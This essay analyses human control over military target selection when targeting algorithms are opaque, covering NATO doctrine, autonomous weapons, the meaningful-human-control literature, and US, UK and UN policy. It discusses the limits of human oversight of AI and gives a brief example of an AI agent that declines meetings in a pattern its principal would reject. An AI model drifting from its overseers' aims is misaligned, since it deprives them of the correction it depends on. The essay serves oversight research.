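# Human control over target identification and engagement when the targeting algorithm is opaque

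## Targeting, human control and opaque algorithms: the background

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, in what order and by what means. Computers now do part of this work. Some programs sort through images, intercepted calls and location data and recommend targets to officers. Some weapons, once a crew has switched them on, attack whatever matches a description loaded in advance. Most governments and commentators agree that humans should keep some control over this work, but they disagree about what that control consists of and what it applies to. These questions get harder when the people in charge cannot tell why an algorithm picked one object over another, a condition that computer scientists and philosophers call opacity.

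### How a target is chosen

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Ekelhof (2018) describes targeting as a planning cycle rather than a single act, with most of the work done long before anyone fires. Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners, and estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

NATO sets out its version of the cycle in the 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, its doctrine for joint targeting. The cycle has six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results, though in practice the phases overlap and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) interprets the cycle as a series of filters. Staff narrow a large pool of candidate targets by applying political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria, several of them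 more than once.

Suppose an army suspects that a warehouse holds rockets. Before any analyst looks at it, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, has approved the broad classes of target that the operation may pursue, and the force commander has turned the political aims into military objectives. In the discovery stage, analysts locate the warehouse and mark it as an entity of interest. During development, they establish what it is, where it stands, what it does and how much it matters to the enemy, and they enter it on a candidate list once the file meets a set standard. Intelligence staff check the file for accuracy. A board then handles validation. The commander or a delegate chairs it, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board decides whether striking the warehouse would serve the commander's objectives and whether the law and the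 rules of engagement allow it. If so, the warehouse goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if, for example, the commander will allow a strike only at night. Sites that international law or alliance policy protects go on a no-strike list.

Staff then match weapons to the target, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and rank the warehouse against the other validated targets. The commander approves the resulting list, which NATO treats as a formal order to engage. Before striking, the crew that flies the mission must still obtain positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the building is a valid military objective, in its function as well as its location.

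Validation determines whether a target is permissible, meaning that the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, while prioritisation determines which permissible targets are preferred, given what the commander wants to achieve. A legal adviser can conclude that a bridge and a fuel depot are both permissible without having a view on which the commander should attack first. Calling an object a "target" has no legal effect. Under AJP-3.9, staff must still make a legal assessment before any engagement, even if the object has already appeared on several target lists.

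Now suppose a launcher drives out of the warehouse and will be out of reach in twenty minutes, too soon for a board to convene. For such cases NATO uses dynamic targeting, a sequence called "find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess". Sensors detect the launcher. Staff determine its identity and coordinates, work out how long they have, and keep watching it and the civilians around it. They check the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage and obtain final approval. Then the crew fires, and staff look for any opportunity the strike has created and measure the result.

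According to Sari, staff apply the same criteria in this compressed version, but less formally and often knowing less about the target than they would in the deliberate cycle. NATO tries to make up for the lost time by planning. For time-sensitive targets, which call for immediate attack, the commander's staff draw up a matrix beforehand that sets out who may approve an engagement and how much collateral damage is acceptable. Much of the judgement about the launcher is therefore made before it appears. NATO also accepts that attacking such targets may involve more risk.

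### The three legal rules

The same law governs the slow and fast targeting cycles. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and never to direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, though NATO members interpret direct participation differently. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian losses that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require attackers to take steps to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, including calling off a strike when it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

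Target verification is one of the precautions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. Customary law contains the same duty. NATO takes "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, using the information reasonably available. Sari points out that verification has to come before proportionality, because weighing civilian harm against military advantage presupposes that the target is a military objective. Sari divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law and identifying the specific person or object.

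### Systems that advise and weapons that select

A decision-support system informs or recommends a decision but applies no force itself. The Israel Defense Forces' Lavender system is one example. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes it as essentially a database of people. It combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. The people who receive the recommendation decide what happens next.

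The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by its operator. The Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, fits this definition. The US Navy developed it against airborne threats such as incoming missiles, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once a crew activates it, the gun searches for threats, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and registers whether it has hit, with no operator input during the engagement.

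People still do part of the selecting, even with Phalanx. Operators of autonomous weapon systems normally define the categories of target in advance by setting a target profile, a set of features that the system matches against its sensor data. Sari concludes that target selection is never wholly automatic, since a person chooses the category and the system searches for instances of it. Much then depends on where the system searches. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces have so far used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians. The ICRC warns that the constraints on where these weapons may be used, and against what, are loosening.

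The distinction between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems has legal consequences, because the rules on weapons apply to the former, whereas at least one human decision always separates the latter from the use of force. But the distinction is a poor measure of how much a person actually decides. Sari notes that some automated processes leave people a substantive decision while others leave them only a confirmation. Wood and colleagues argue that systems which recommend targets may let people offload the choice of whom to kill, whereas narrow autonomous weapons mostly raise simpler worries about reliability. An analyst who approves a list of names in a hurry may exercise less judgement than a ship's officer who switches on Phalanx in an empty stretch of sea. Ekelhof concludes that the debate should concern autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons, because target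 selection runs through several phases of the targeting cycle and much of it has no direct connection to any weapon.

### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. A month earlier, a defence minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. The group compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry considered an unmanned aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. It wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal provided the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise, which by implication ruled out fully autonomous weapons, but argued that the doctrine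 note cast doubt on it and that the government had to spell out what human control meant. Setting some parameters of a mission, which someone always does, is not enough to count as human control.

The group therefore called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

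The phrase spread quickly. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, records that people had begun to use it without the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon system, some control over its critical functions and some control over each attack. These demands differ greatly in strength. An off switch gives a crew some control over a weapon system, but it does not help them judge whether the next object the system fires at is a lawful target.

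Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to give the term firmer content by looking at how soldiers, pilots and sailors control weapons already in use. They start from a case that everyone would exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, and yet has no meaningful control, because the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. From this case and from current practice they derive three elements:

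- Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have sufficient information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote partly against a stricter standard, proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. It required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that hardly any commander in history has met this standard, since even a thrown rock cannot be called back. They also want a definition that allows supervised defensive guns, which at least thirty countries have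 and whose crews do not press a button for each shot. Their reply is convincing against the demand for complete knowledge, but weaker for weapons that select their targets after launch, because a person throwing a rock has seen what is there and the rock goes roughly where it was aimed.

Their second element requires only enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, which concerns which targets are permissible. It does not cover whether this target should have been attacked first, and nobody can control that choice either without some idea of what the right choice would be.

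The definitions reflect a disagreement about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some writers regard it as a design principle that helps armed forces comply with existing law. Others regard it as an additional requirement, and would consider a weapon without it unacceptable even if the weapon could comply with every existing rule.

A year later, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the idea to two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and a human who presses "fire" on a computer's prompt without understanding the situation does not supply that control. The paper builds on earlier demands by Article 36, where Moyes was the managing partner. Roff and Moyes call for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; users with accurate information about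 the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with the possibility of intervening; and accountability. They also argue that control is exercised at different stages, by designers and trainers before a war, operators during attacks, and investigators and courts afterwards.

### Three sources of opacity

Article 36 wanted operators to know why an object had been suggested, and Roff and Moyes wanted users to be able to question the system about its reasoning. An opaque system prevents both, for reasons that can be largely unrelated.

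One reason targeting algorithms can be opaque is their complexity. A neural network extracts patterns from a large set of examples, and no programmer writes those patterns down. Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that such a system is typically opaque even to an expert, who will not know what pattern it identified or how. The patterns may also shift when new data or feedback comes in. Müller notes that other philosophers suspect a double standard, because people demand explanations from machines that humans often fail to give for their own decisions. That is a fair point about human decision-makers, but it does not help an officer judge a particular recommendation.

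Secrecy is another source of opacity. Wood and colleagues note that much about the design of military systems is classified, and what outsiders know about Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. NATO members also guard their cyber capabilities so closely that, according to AJP-3.9, NATO staff may have limited insight into how a member has developed a target for a cyber operation, although the member must provide the minimum information needed for a legal review.

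The remaining source, which is harder to notice, is that sometimes nobody has made the criteria explicit, so there is nothing to disclose. Ekelhof found that the political guidance at the top of the targeting cycle is often very broad and vague, and that the commander's objectives may be vague too. The law also has no formula for the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and Article 36 stresses that finding it takes a moral judgement. Experienced officers can often work with loose guidance, and a colleague can press them for their reasons. Software needs a definite rule or a set of labelled examples. If the guidance provides neither, whoever writes the rule or labels the examples decides the criteria, perhaps without noticing that they are making a decision.

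*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, an article about civilian classifiers such as spam filters and credit scores, gives a somewhat different list of sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine learning. Technical illiteracy matters in a headquarters too, since a model that its engineers can follow may still be too complex for the officer who uses it. The list omits unstated criteria, the source of opacity that better access to the model does least to remove.

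In an invented example, an army uses a neural network to score people as suspected fighters, and its officers complain that they cannot understand it. The engineers replace it with a table that anyone can read. Changing phones counts for three points, moving house for two, and sharing a chat group with a known fighter for four. Anyone with seven points or more goes to an analyst for review. An officer can now redo the sum by hand, so the complexity is gone, but the secrecy remains because the intelligence agency that supplies the list of known fighters will not reveal how it compiled it. Nobody has decided what the points measure, either. Seven points could stand for membership of an armed group, the danger a person poses or that person's value to the enemy, and the law treats these differently. The officer can therefore explain exactly how a man reached seven points, but not whether the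 system was right to flag him.

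## Why control needs a standard of appropriate action

The officer with the points table can still strike a name off the list. This is useful but falls short of control, because removing a name corrects the system only if the name did not belong there, and the officer cannot tell whether it did.

### The argument

The reasoning behind this verdict applies to any process that someone wants to control:

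1. Controlling a process means steering it towards a wanted result and correcting it when it departs from that result.
2. Nobody can deliberately correct a departure without recognising it as one.
3. Recognising a departure means comparing what the process does with a standard of what it should do.
4. A person who has no such standard can therefore stop the process but cannot correct it.
5. Selecting targets is a process of this kind. Anyone who is to control a system's selections therefore needs a standard of appropriate action, meaning an idea of what would count as acting rightly in the situation, against which the system's output is right or wrong.

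A veto achieves little without a standard for using it. In an invented example, a system flags 100 people as fighters, but ten of them are civilians. An officer who cannot tell which are which vetoes twenty names at random. On average, this removes two civilians and eighteen fighters, so eight of the remaining eighty names are civilians, and the error rate is still one in ten. A second officer can recognise half of the civilians and vetoes only those five names, which leaves five civilians among ninety-five names, or one in nineteen. The first officer could be sure of removing every civilian only by vetoing the whole list.

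The random veto did spare two civilians, and that alone makes the power to halt an attack matter. An officer may also follow the sensible rule that nobody should attack on a recommendation that nobody can justify. That rule is a standard of a kind, but it governs whether to use the system at all and does not help anyone tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones.

The first premise implies that causal power over a process, such as having an off switch, is not enough for control. If it were enough, the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on would be in control, and the phrase "meaningful human control" came into use largely to exclude such cases. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems generally, makes the same distinction. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without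 real judgement, is part of the decision process but does not oversee it.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers build the comparison in the third premise into machines. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes an early example, the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's shaft spins a set of weights. If the load lightens and the engine speeds up, the weights fly apart and move a linkage that closes the throttle. The engine then slows, and the weights come back together.

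The loop has a reference value *r*, the speed the engine should hold, and a measurement *y*, the speed it actually has. The difference between them is the error:

*e* = *r* − *y*

The controller acts to shrink the error, *e*. Suppose *r* is 100 turns a minute and *y* is 110. The error is −10, so the controller closes the throttle. Without the measurement, the throttle would stay where someone last set it, whatever the engine did, which engineers call an open loop. Without the throttle, anyone with a gauge could read the error, but it would persist. Without *r*, there would be no basis for calling 110 too fast or too slow, even with more measurements.

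Accounts of human oversight tend to concentrate on what the overseer can observe and how they can intervene. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which tries to give research on oversight a common basis, effective oversight depends on detectable errors, an overseer able to identify them, and interventions that work. But detecting and identifying errors requires a standard of correct action as well as information about what the system is doing. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* bases control first of all on knowledge of the weapon, combined with awareness of the situation on the ground. An officer needs both, but even complete knowledge of how a drone's classifier works and of everything in the street below would not determine which person there, if any, the drone ought to select as a target.

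Someone chose the governor's reference speed to suit the mill's needs. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems serve human purposes, a standard's authority still comes from people or institutions, even if they delegate its application to a machine.

The loop is too simple a model of targeting. The governor keeps a single quantity at a single value, but whether an attack is appropriate depends on the target's legal status, the expected harm, the military gain and sometimes factors nobody anticipated. These have no common unit.

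Measurement is also much harder. An engine's turns are easy to count, but it may take months to find out whether a man who was killed was a fighter, and it may never be known. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, observe that Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, an account of how people supervise automated processes, was developed around physical systems with clear ground truth, where some independent fact settles whether the output was right. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that there is no such ground truth for "safe enough". Åström and Murray list sensor noise among the drawbacks of feedback, because the loop can react to false readings. An officer with bad intelligence can likewise override a correct recommendation.

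The most serious difference is timing. Feedback acts only after a departure from the standard has begun. An engine can run too fast for a few seconds without harm, but a strike on the wrong house can't be undone. The officer therefore has to compare the standard with what the system recommends or is about to do, and must rely on a prediction, because the result can only improve the next attack. This makes a clear standard more important in targeting than in an engine room, where the crew can correct errors after they appear.

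### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobic who sees every reason to help someone in the street but cannot go outside has a mechanism that does not respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and its software as part of the mechanism through which soldiers act. They conclude that a system under meaningful human control must satisfy two conditions, tracking and tracing.

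Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. This requirement uses conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would register children at a target if they were there, and would not if they weren't. It must also behave differently if the people in charge had different moral reasons. A probabilistic system can qualify, but someone has to set a threshold for how reliably it must respond.

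Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. In one example, a classifier learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and has made no mistakes so far, but it relies on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would call a husky in the snow a wolf. People can see that this is a fault only because they already know that the animal matters and the snow does not. With a score for "suspected fighter", it may be unclear which patterns in the data are relevant and which are incidental.

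Tracking therefore presupposes that someone can identify the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition does not settle whose reasons count, and they write that designers must first identify the relevant people, the relevant reasons and the degree of responsiveness that the situation requires. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which applies their account to swarms of robots in disaster response, likewise puts deciding which moral reasons are relevant before choosing the sensors. Staff also need to identify the reasons to test the conditionals. To check whether a target list responds to a commander's reasons, they would change a reason, for example from cutting off supplies to protecting a retreat, and see whether the list changes. If nobody can say what the list ought to reflect, nobody can tell whether it changed in the right way.

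A harder case is a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it tracks the commander's reasons, however bad, and the commander is plainly culpable. Baum and colleagues side with the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they move anyone. On this view, responding to what the commander wants is not enough for meaningful human control.

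The first verdict is more useful for the argument from control because it separates whether the commander controls the attack from whether the attack is right. Having a standard makes control possible, and the commander directs the attack by one, so the attack is the commander's own doing. It is still a crime because the standard is the wrong one, and acting rightly requires a standard that the law and the mission support.

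Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Nobody has to follow the model's inner workings, so opacity does not automatically rule out tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In this case nobody meets both requirements, even though everyone means well.

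They doubt that commanders could meet it at present. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that particular battlespace, the need for closer supervision, the means of shutting it down at once, its resistance to enemy tampering and the training of its operators. Most of these items concern the weapon, and a general could learn about them from engineers. But to judge whether the weapon will comply with the law in a particular place, the general also needs an idea of what compliance would look like there.

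### Permissible and preferred targets

In targeting, the standard covers which targets are permissible and which of those are preferred. The law determines which are permissible but has few rules for choosing among them. Under Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, if several military objectives offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Otherwise, the order of preference depends on the commander's aims.

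A system can therefore list something that is not a permissible target, or list only permissible targets but rank them in the wrong order. A lawyer who knows the law thoroughly can catch the first error but may have no way to notice the second. If a model merges both layers into one score, a reviewer cannot tell whether a low score means "probably a civilian" or "a fighter of little importance".

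Different actors set each layer of the standard. States make the law by treaty and custom, which change slowly, while commanders set the aims within political limits and may change them overnight. *The Ineliminable Anchor* holds that an institution must specify who may set and revise the standards its systems state. This matters in practice because a ranking model fitted to last month's aims can keep producing lists of lawful targets that no longer match the current aims.

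The layers also overlap, because the military advantage in a proportionality judgement depends partly on what the attack is for. Destroying a bridge brings a large advantage if an enemy column is about to cross it, but very little once the column has passed. An officer who does not know the purpose of an attack may therefore be unable to judge whether it is lawful, let alone whether it should take priority.

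Errors in the preferred layer are easy to miss because each decision can look fine by itself. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a research group and declines meetings when there is a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. After a week, most of the declined meetings turn out to be with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head regards mentoring as a central duty and would have rejected this pattern, but no single refusal revealed it. Baum and colleagues describe this as a failure to track distal reasons, the plans, values and duties behind many separate actions, as opposed to the proximal reasons for each one.

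A targeting system could fail in the same way. Suppose a commander wants to open a route for aircraft, and the system keeps recommending trucks as targets because they are easy to find. Every truck passes legal review and every approved strike is lawful, but after a week the air defences are still intact.

To prevent this, Baum and colleagues want the person who delegates a task to write down the task's purposes in order of priority, the limits on what the system may do, what to consider in cases the rules do not settle, and when the system must hand the matter back. In military terms, the limits would cover much of the permissible layer, and the purposes would cover the preferred one. They do not expect the document to be complete. They say people can only partly articulate their deeper reasons, and they want the document revised whenever a review of the system's behaviour finds something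 it missed.

### Good judgement without written rules

An experienced officer may seem to need no standard. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, draw on the Aristotelian tradition in ethics, in which a person of good character sees the right way to act without deriving it from a rule. They argue that no one can codify this ability, and that if someone could, engineers would probably have programmed it into the machine already.

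Wood and Rebera's example is the "naked soldier", an enemy combatant whom the law allows soldiers to attack but who is bathing or enjoying the sun. A targeting system may correctly classify him as a lawful target and miss everything that would make a human hesitate. They add that people can notice something that matters, and stop, even when they were not looking for it. If they are right, officers cannot write down what a standard would require them to, and having to try may make them worse at their work.

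The argument requires a standard, but the standard need not be written down. Watt's governor contains no written rule, yet its weights and linkage set a definite speed for the engine. The officer who lowers the rifle on seeing a soldier bathing compares the situation with a sense of what would be right and finds that shooting does not fit. If the officer could not tell a fitting response from an unfitting one, there would be no reason to call this good judgement.

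One of Wood and Rebera's own cases supports the reply. A security service uses an opaque system to flag possible threats, and the system flags an unarmed man. A member of staff checks the video, sees that the man has no weapon and takes no action. The check works because the reviewer knows what the system is supposed to find and can see whether the man is armed. If the reviewer saw only a score, or had no definition of "threat", even good judgement would not be enough to tell whether the flag was correct.

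A list of criteria is still useful, even though the objection shows that no list will be complete and that an officer should be free to depart from one. An unwritten standard works only where the person who holds it is present and can perceive what matters, but a machine applies whatever its makers built in. Two officers with unwritten standards may also disagree for months without finding out.

Wood and Rebera hold that operators need knowledge of the system as well as judgement. Setting limits on its use requires at least a minimal understanding of how it functions and what mistakes it might make, and anyone who lacks this understanding should not deploy it. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who cannot look inside the animal but knows its habits and can read its signals. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also proposes the handler as the model for working with opaque systems.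 The comparison fits the argument because a handler must know what a dog should be doing to tell that it is misbehaving.

Their advice on when to delegate is harder to accept. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with use, and recommend an opaque system only to someone who would otherwise run out. On their imaginary meter of judgement, which runs from 100 to 0, a person who delegated for good reason should end the day close to 0. This may do no harm if the system attacks incoming missiles, but if it recommends targets, the person reviewing them is running out of the judgement needed to assess them.

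### Reliable systems without a human in the loop

In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, Davidovic (2022) challenges the demand for human control by arguing that some systems work better without a person approving each step. Whether they do is an empirical question. If a ship's defences stop more missiles when nobody intervenes, it is hard to justify a human in the loop on grounds of safety.

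Davidovic also doubts that the human in the loop contributes much even when there is time. Her main example is CODE, a project in which one person supervises a group of drones searching for targets. The operator seems to have ample control, because they draw the search area, confirm each target and accept the plan of attack. But developers test such a system together with its operators, and adjust the display or the training until the operators reliably accept the right outcome. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting information, and the testers begin to agree with the algorithm. Accuracy improves, but it becomes doubtful how much the operators still decide.

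Both points are strong objections to the button-presser, but they still depend on a standard, because "works better" and "right outcome" make sense only relative to one. A reliability figure is the share of outputs that are correct, and someone has to decide what counts as correct before anyone can calculate it. In the school bus example, the developers are entitled to hide the distracting object only because they know from some other source that the target was legitimate. If they were wrong, the same procedure would train operators to approve unlawful attacks, and the accuracy score would still rise.

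A high accuracy figure may also cover only one layer of the targeting decision. For example, a system may recognise rocket launchers correctly 99 times in 100, but that figure does not measure whether launchers are what the commander most needs to hit that day.

Davidovic accepts much of this. She grants that human judgement can enter during development, testing or deployment, and points to Aegis, a naval defence system in use since the 1970s that can engage more than a hundred targets at once. The ship's commander picks "doctrines" that give Aegis more or less freedom against different kinds of threat, which translates the commander's intent into the system's behaviour without the commander making every decision. Limits set in advance may not be enough for a particular attack, but a commander must at least have an intent in order to set them.

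Her last argument is that choosing one target based on certain information is morally no different from describing a class of targets based on equally good information. She imagines a base that automatically defends itself against anyone in known enemy territory who wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and approaches the base. The argument is persuasive for this case, where a person has stated the description and can defend each part of it. It does not extend to a model that has learned its own criteria from data, because nobody has given a description. As machines become more reliable, a person may have less need to approve each attack, but someone must still specify what the machines should do reliably.

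### People who cannot explain their choices

Commanders often work with vague guidance, and experienced analysts may be unable to say why one file worried them more than another. This strengthens the objection, reported by Müller, that opaque software is held to a double standard. According to this objection, if commanders could control staff whose criteria were unclear, they can control software in the same way.

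The objection is partly correct. A headquarters that cannot explain what makes one target better than another has weak control over that choice, whether analysts or algorithms make it. The argument from control therefore applies to both, and weak control over analysts is no reason to accept weak control over algorithms.

But delegating to a person differs from delegating to an AI agent in how mistakes can be corrected. Baum and colleagues explain that delegation to people works through shared understanding that each side can check. Subordinates absorb an organisation's aims through training and daily work, and a superior can ask whether they see why something matters and correct them if they don't. An AI agent has not learned those aims in the same way, and a conversation may not change its underlying dispositions. A chat-based system can answer the superior's question, but its answer may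 not match what produced the recommendation. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree. Still, a superior who corrects an analyst's bad reasoning can expect the correction to carry over to the next file.

A vague standard can also spread mistakes further through a model than through an analyst. An analyst's mistaken hunch affects only the files that analyst handles, and colleagues may not share it. A model applies the same criteria to every candidate in the database, so a mistake recurs across cases with no colleague to disagree. If the people who labelled the training examples could not say what they were looking for, the model still learns from their hunches, and the officers who receive its scores no longer have anyone to ask about the criteria.

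## What current rules require of the human, and what they leave undefined

Governments could require someone to state a system's criteria before anyone uses it. Three texts currently bear on this: a US Department of Defense directive, the British Ministry of Defence's policy, and a text that a UN expert group in Geneva has been drafting since 2024. Each relies on the word "appropriate" to describe the human's role. They differ in how much someone must specify beforehand, including the types of target, the area, the duration and how certain a match must be.

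### The US directive

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had kept the phrase from 2012 and missed a chance to clarify it.

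The directive's rules on area and duration are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander may intend ten minutes over a harbour or two days over a province.

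The directive covers target types in its approval process. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, operating environment or intended targets requires a new review, so someone has to describe the intended targets at the outset. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt, which covers the Phalanx gun in its usual role. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that attack people, but no exemption covers them, so they must go through the review unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it in a case of urgent military need.

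The directive contains no certainty threshold. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, and a senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the department distinguishes from the lowest possible risk.

An unintended engagement is one against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Testers can use this definition as a standard by comparing what the weapon hit with what the commander meant it to hit. But the standard is only as clear as the commander's intention. If a commander meant to hit "fighters" but never decided what makes someone a fighter, nobody can say which engagements were unintended.

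The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. It does not identify these people, so a weapon might meet the requirement because its engineers can explain it, even if its operator cannot. The directive is more specific about the operator's display, which must show the system's status and make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. Showing status is much less than Article 36 demanded in 2013. A screen can show that a weapon is tracking a vehicle and ready to fire without indicating why it picked that vehicle.

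The directive also defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley has therefore not selected a target under the directive, although Sari counts choosing a category as part of target selection.

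Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, yet they may find and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention and prioritise the ones the operator selects. An opaque model can therefore determine which potential targets the operator sees, and the order in which the weapon attacks the selected ones, without senior review.

The Pentagon's own push to put AI into weapons has created pressure to revise the text. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (July 2026) argued that the department should update its definitions rather than replace them, because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

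### British policy

In its 2022 policy on AI in defence, the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A supervisor may see a school bus enter the area and stop the attack, whereas someone who set the limits that morning may not know the bus is there. The advocacy group Article 36 had objected to the British position in 2013, partly because someone always sets some parameters of a mission.

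The policy does not specify types of target, area, duration or level of certainty, because these depend on context. One of its ethical principles does address opacity, requiring that the relevant people "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Including outputs is useful because an officer can understand how a model works in general without understanding why it flagged a particular man.

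An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, lists three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Forces that fight together may therefore agree about the law but differ over how much a human must do.

### The UN draft

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it for particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts met for thirty days to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It worked from a draft called the rolling text, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed and revised.

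The draft text's wording for the human role kept changing. In December 2025, it was "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, 2025). Paragraph 12 of the 5 June 2026 version, one of several listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), called for an appropriate level of human judgement and control. By the end, delegates were discussing "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. None of these phrases includes the word "meaningful", and campaigners held an event during the last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

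Paragraph 12A of the June draft added a requirement for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". On a strict reading, a person must judge the legality of each attack based on the circumstances at the time. On a looser reading, a person may make the assessment while planning the mission, and the weapon may then attack several targets within the limits that person set. Suppose a drone spends six hours searching a valley for artillery. Under the strict reading, an officer must assess each gun before the drone fires on it. Under the looser one, the officer's assessment at launch can cover all the guns, even if civilians have since taken shelter beside one.

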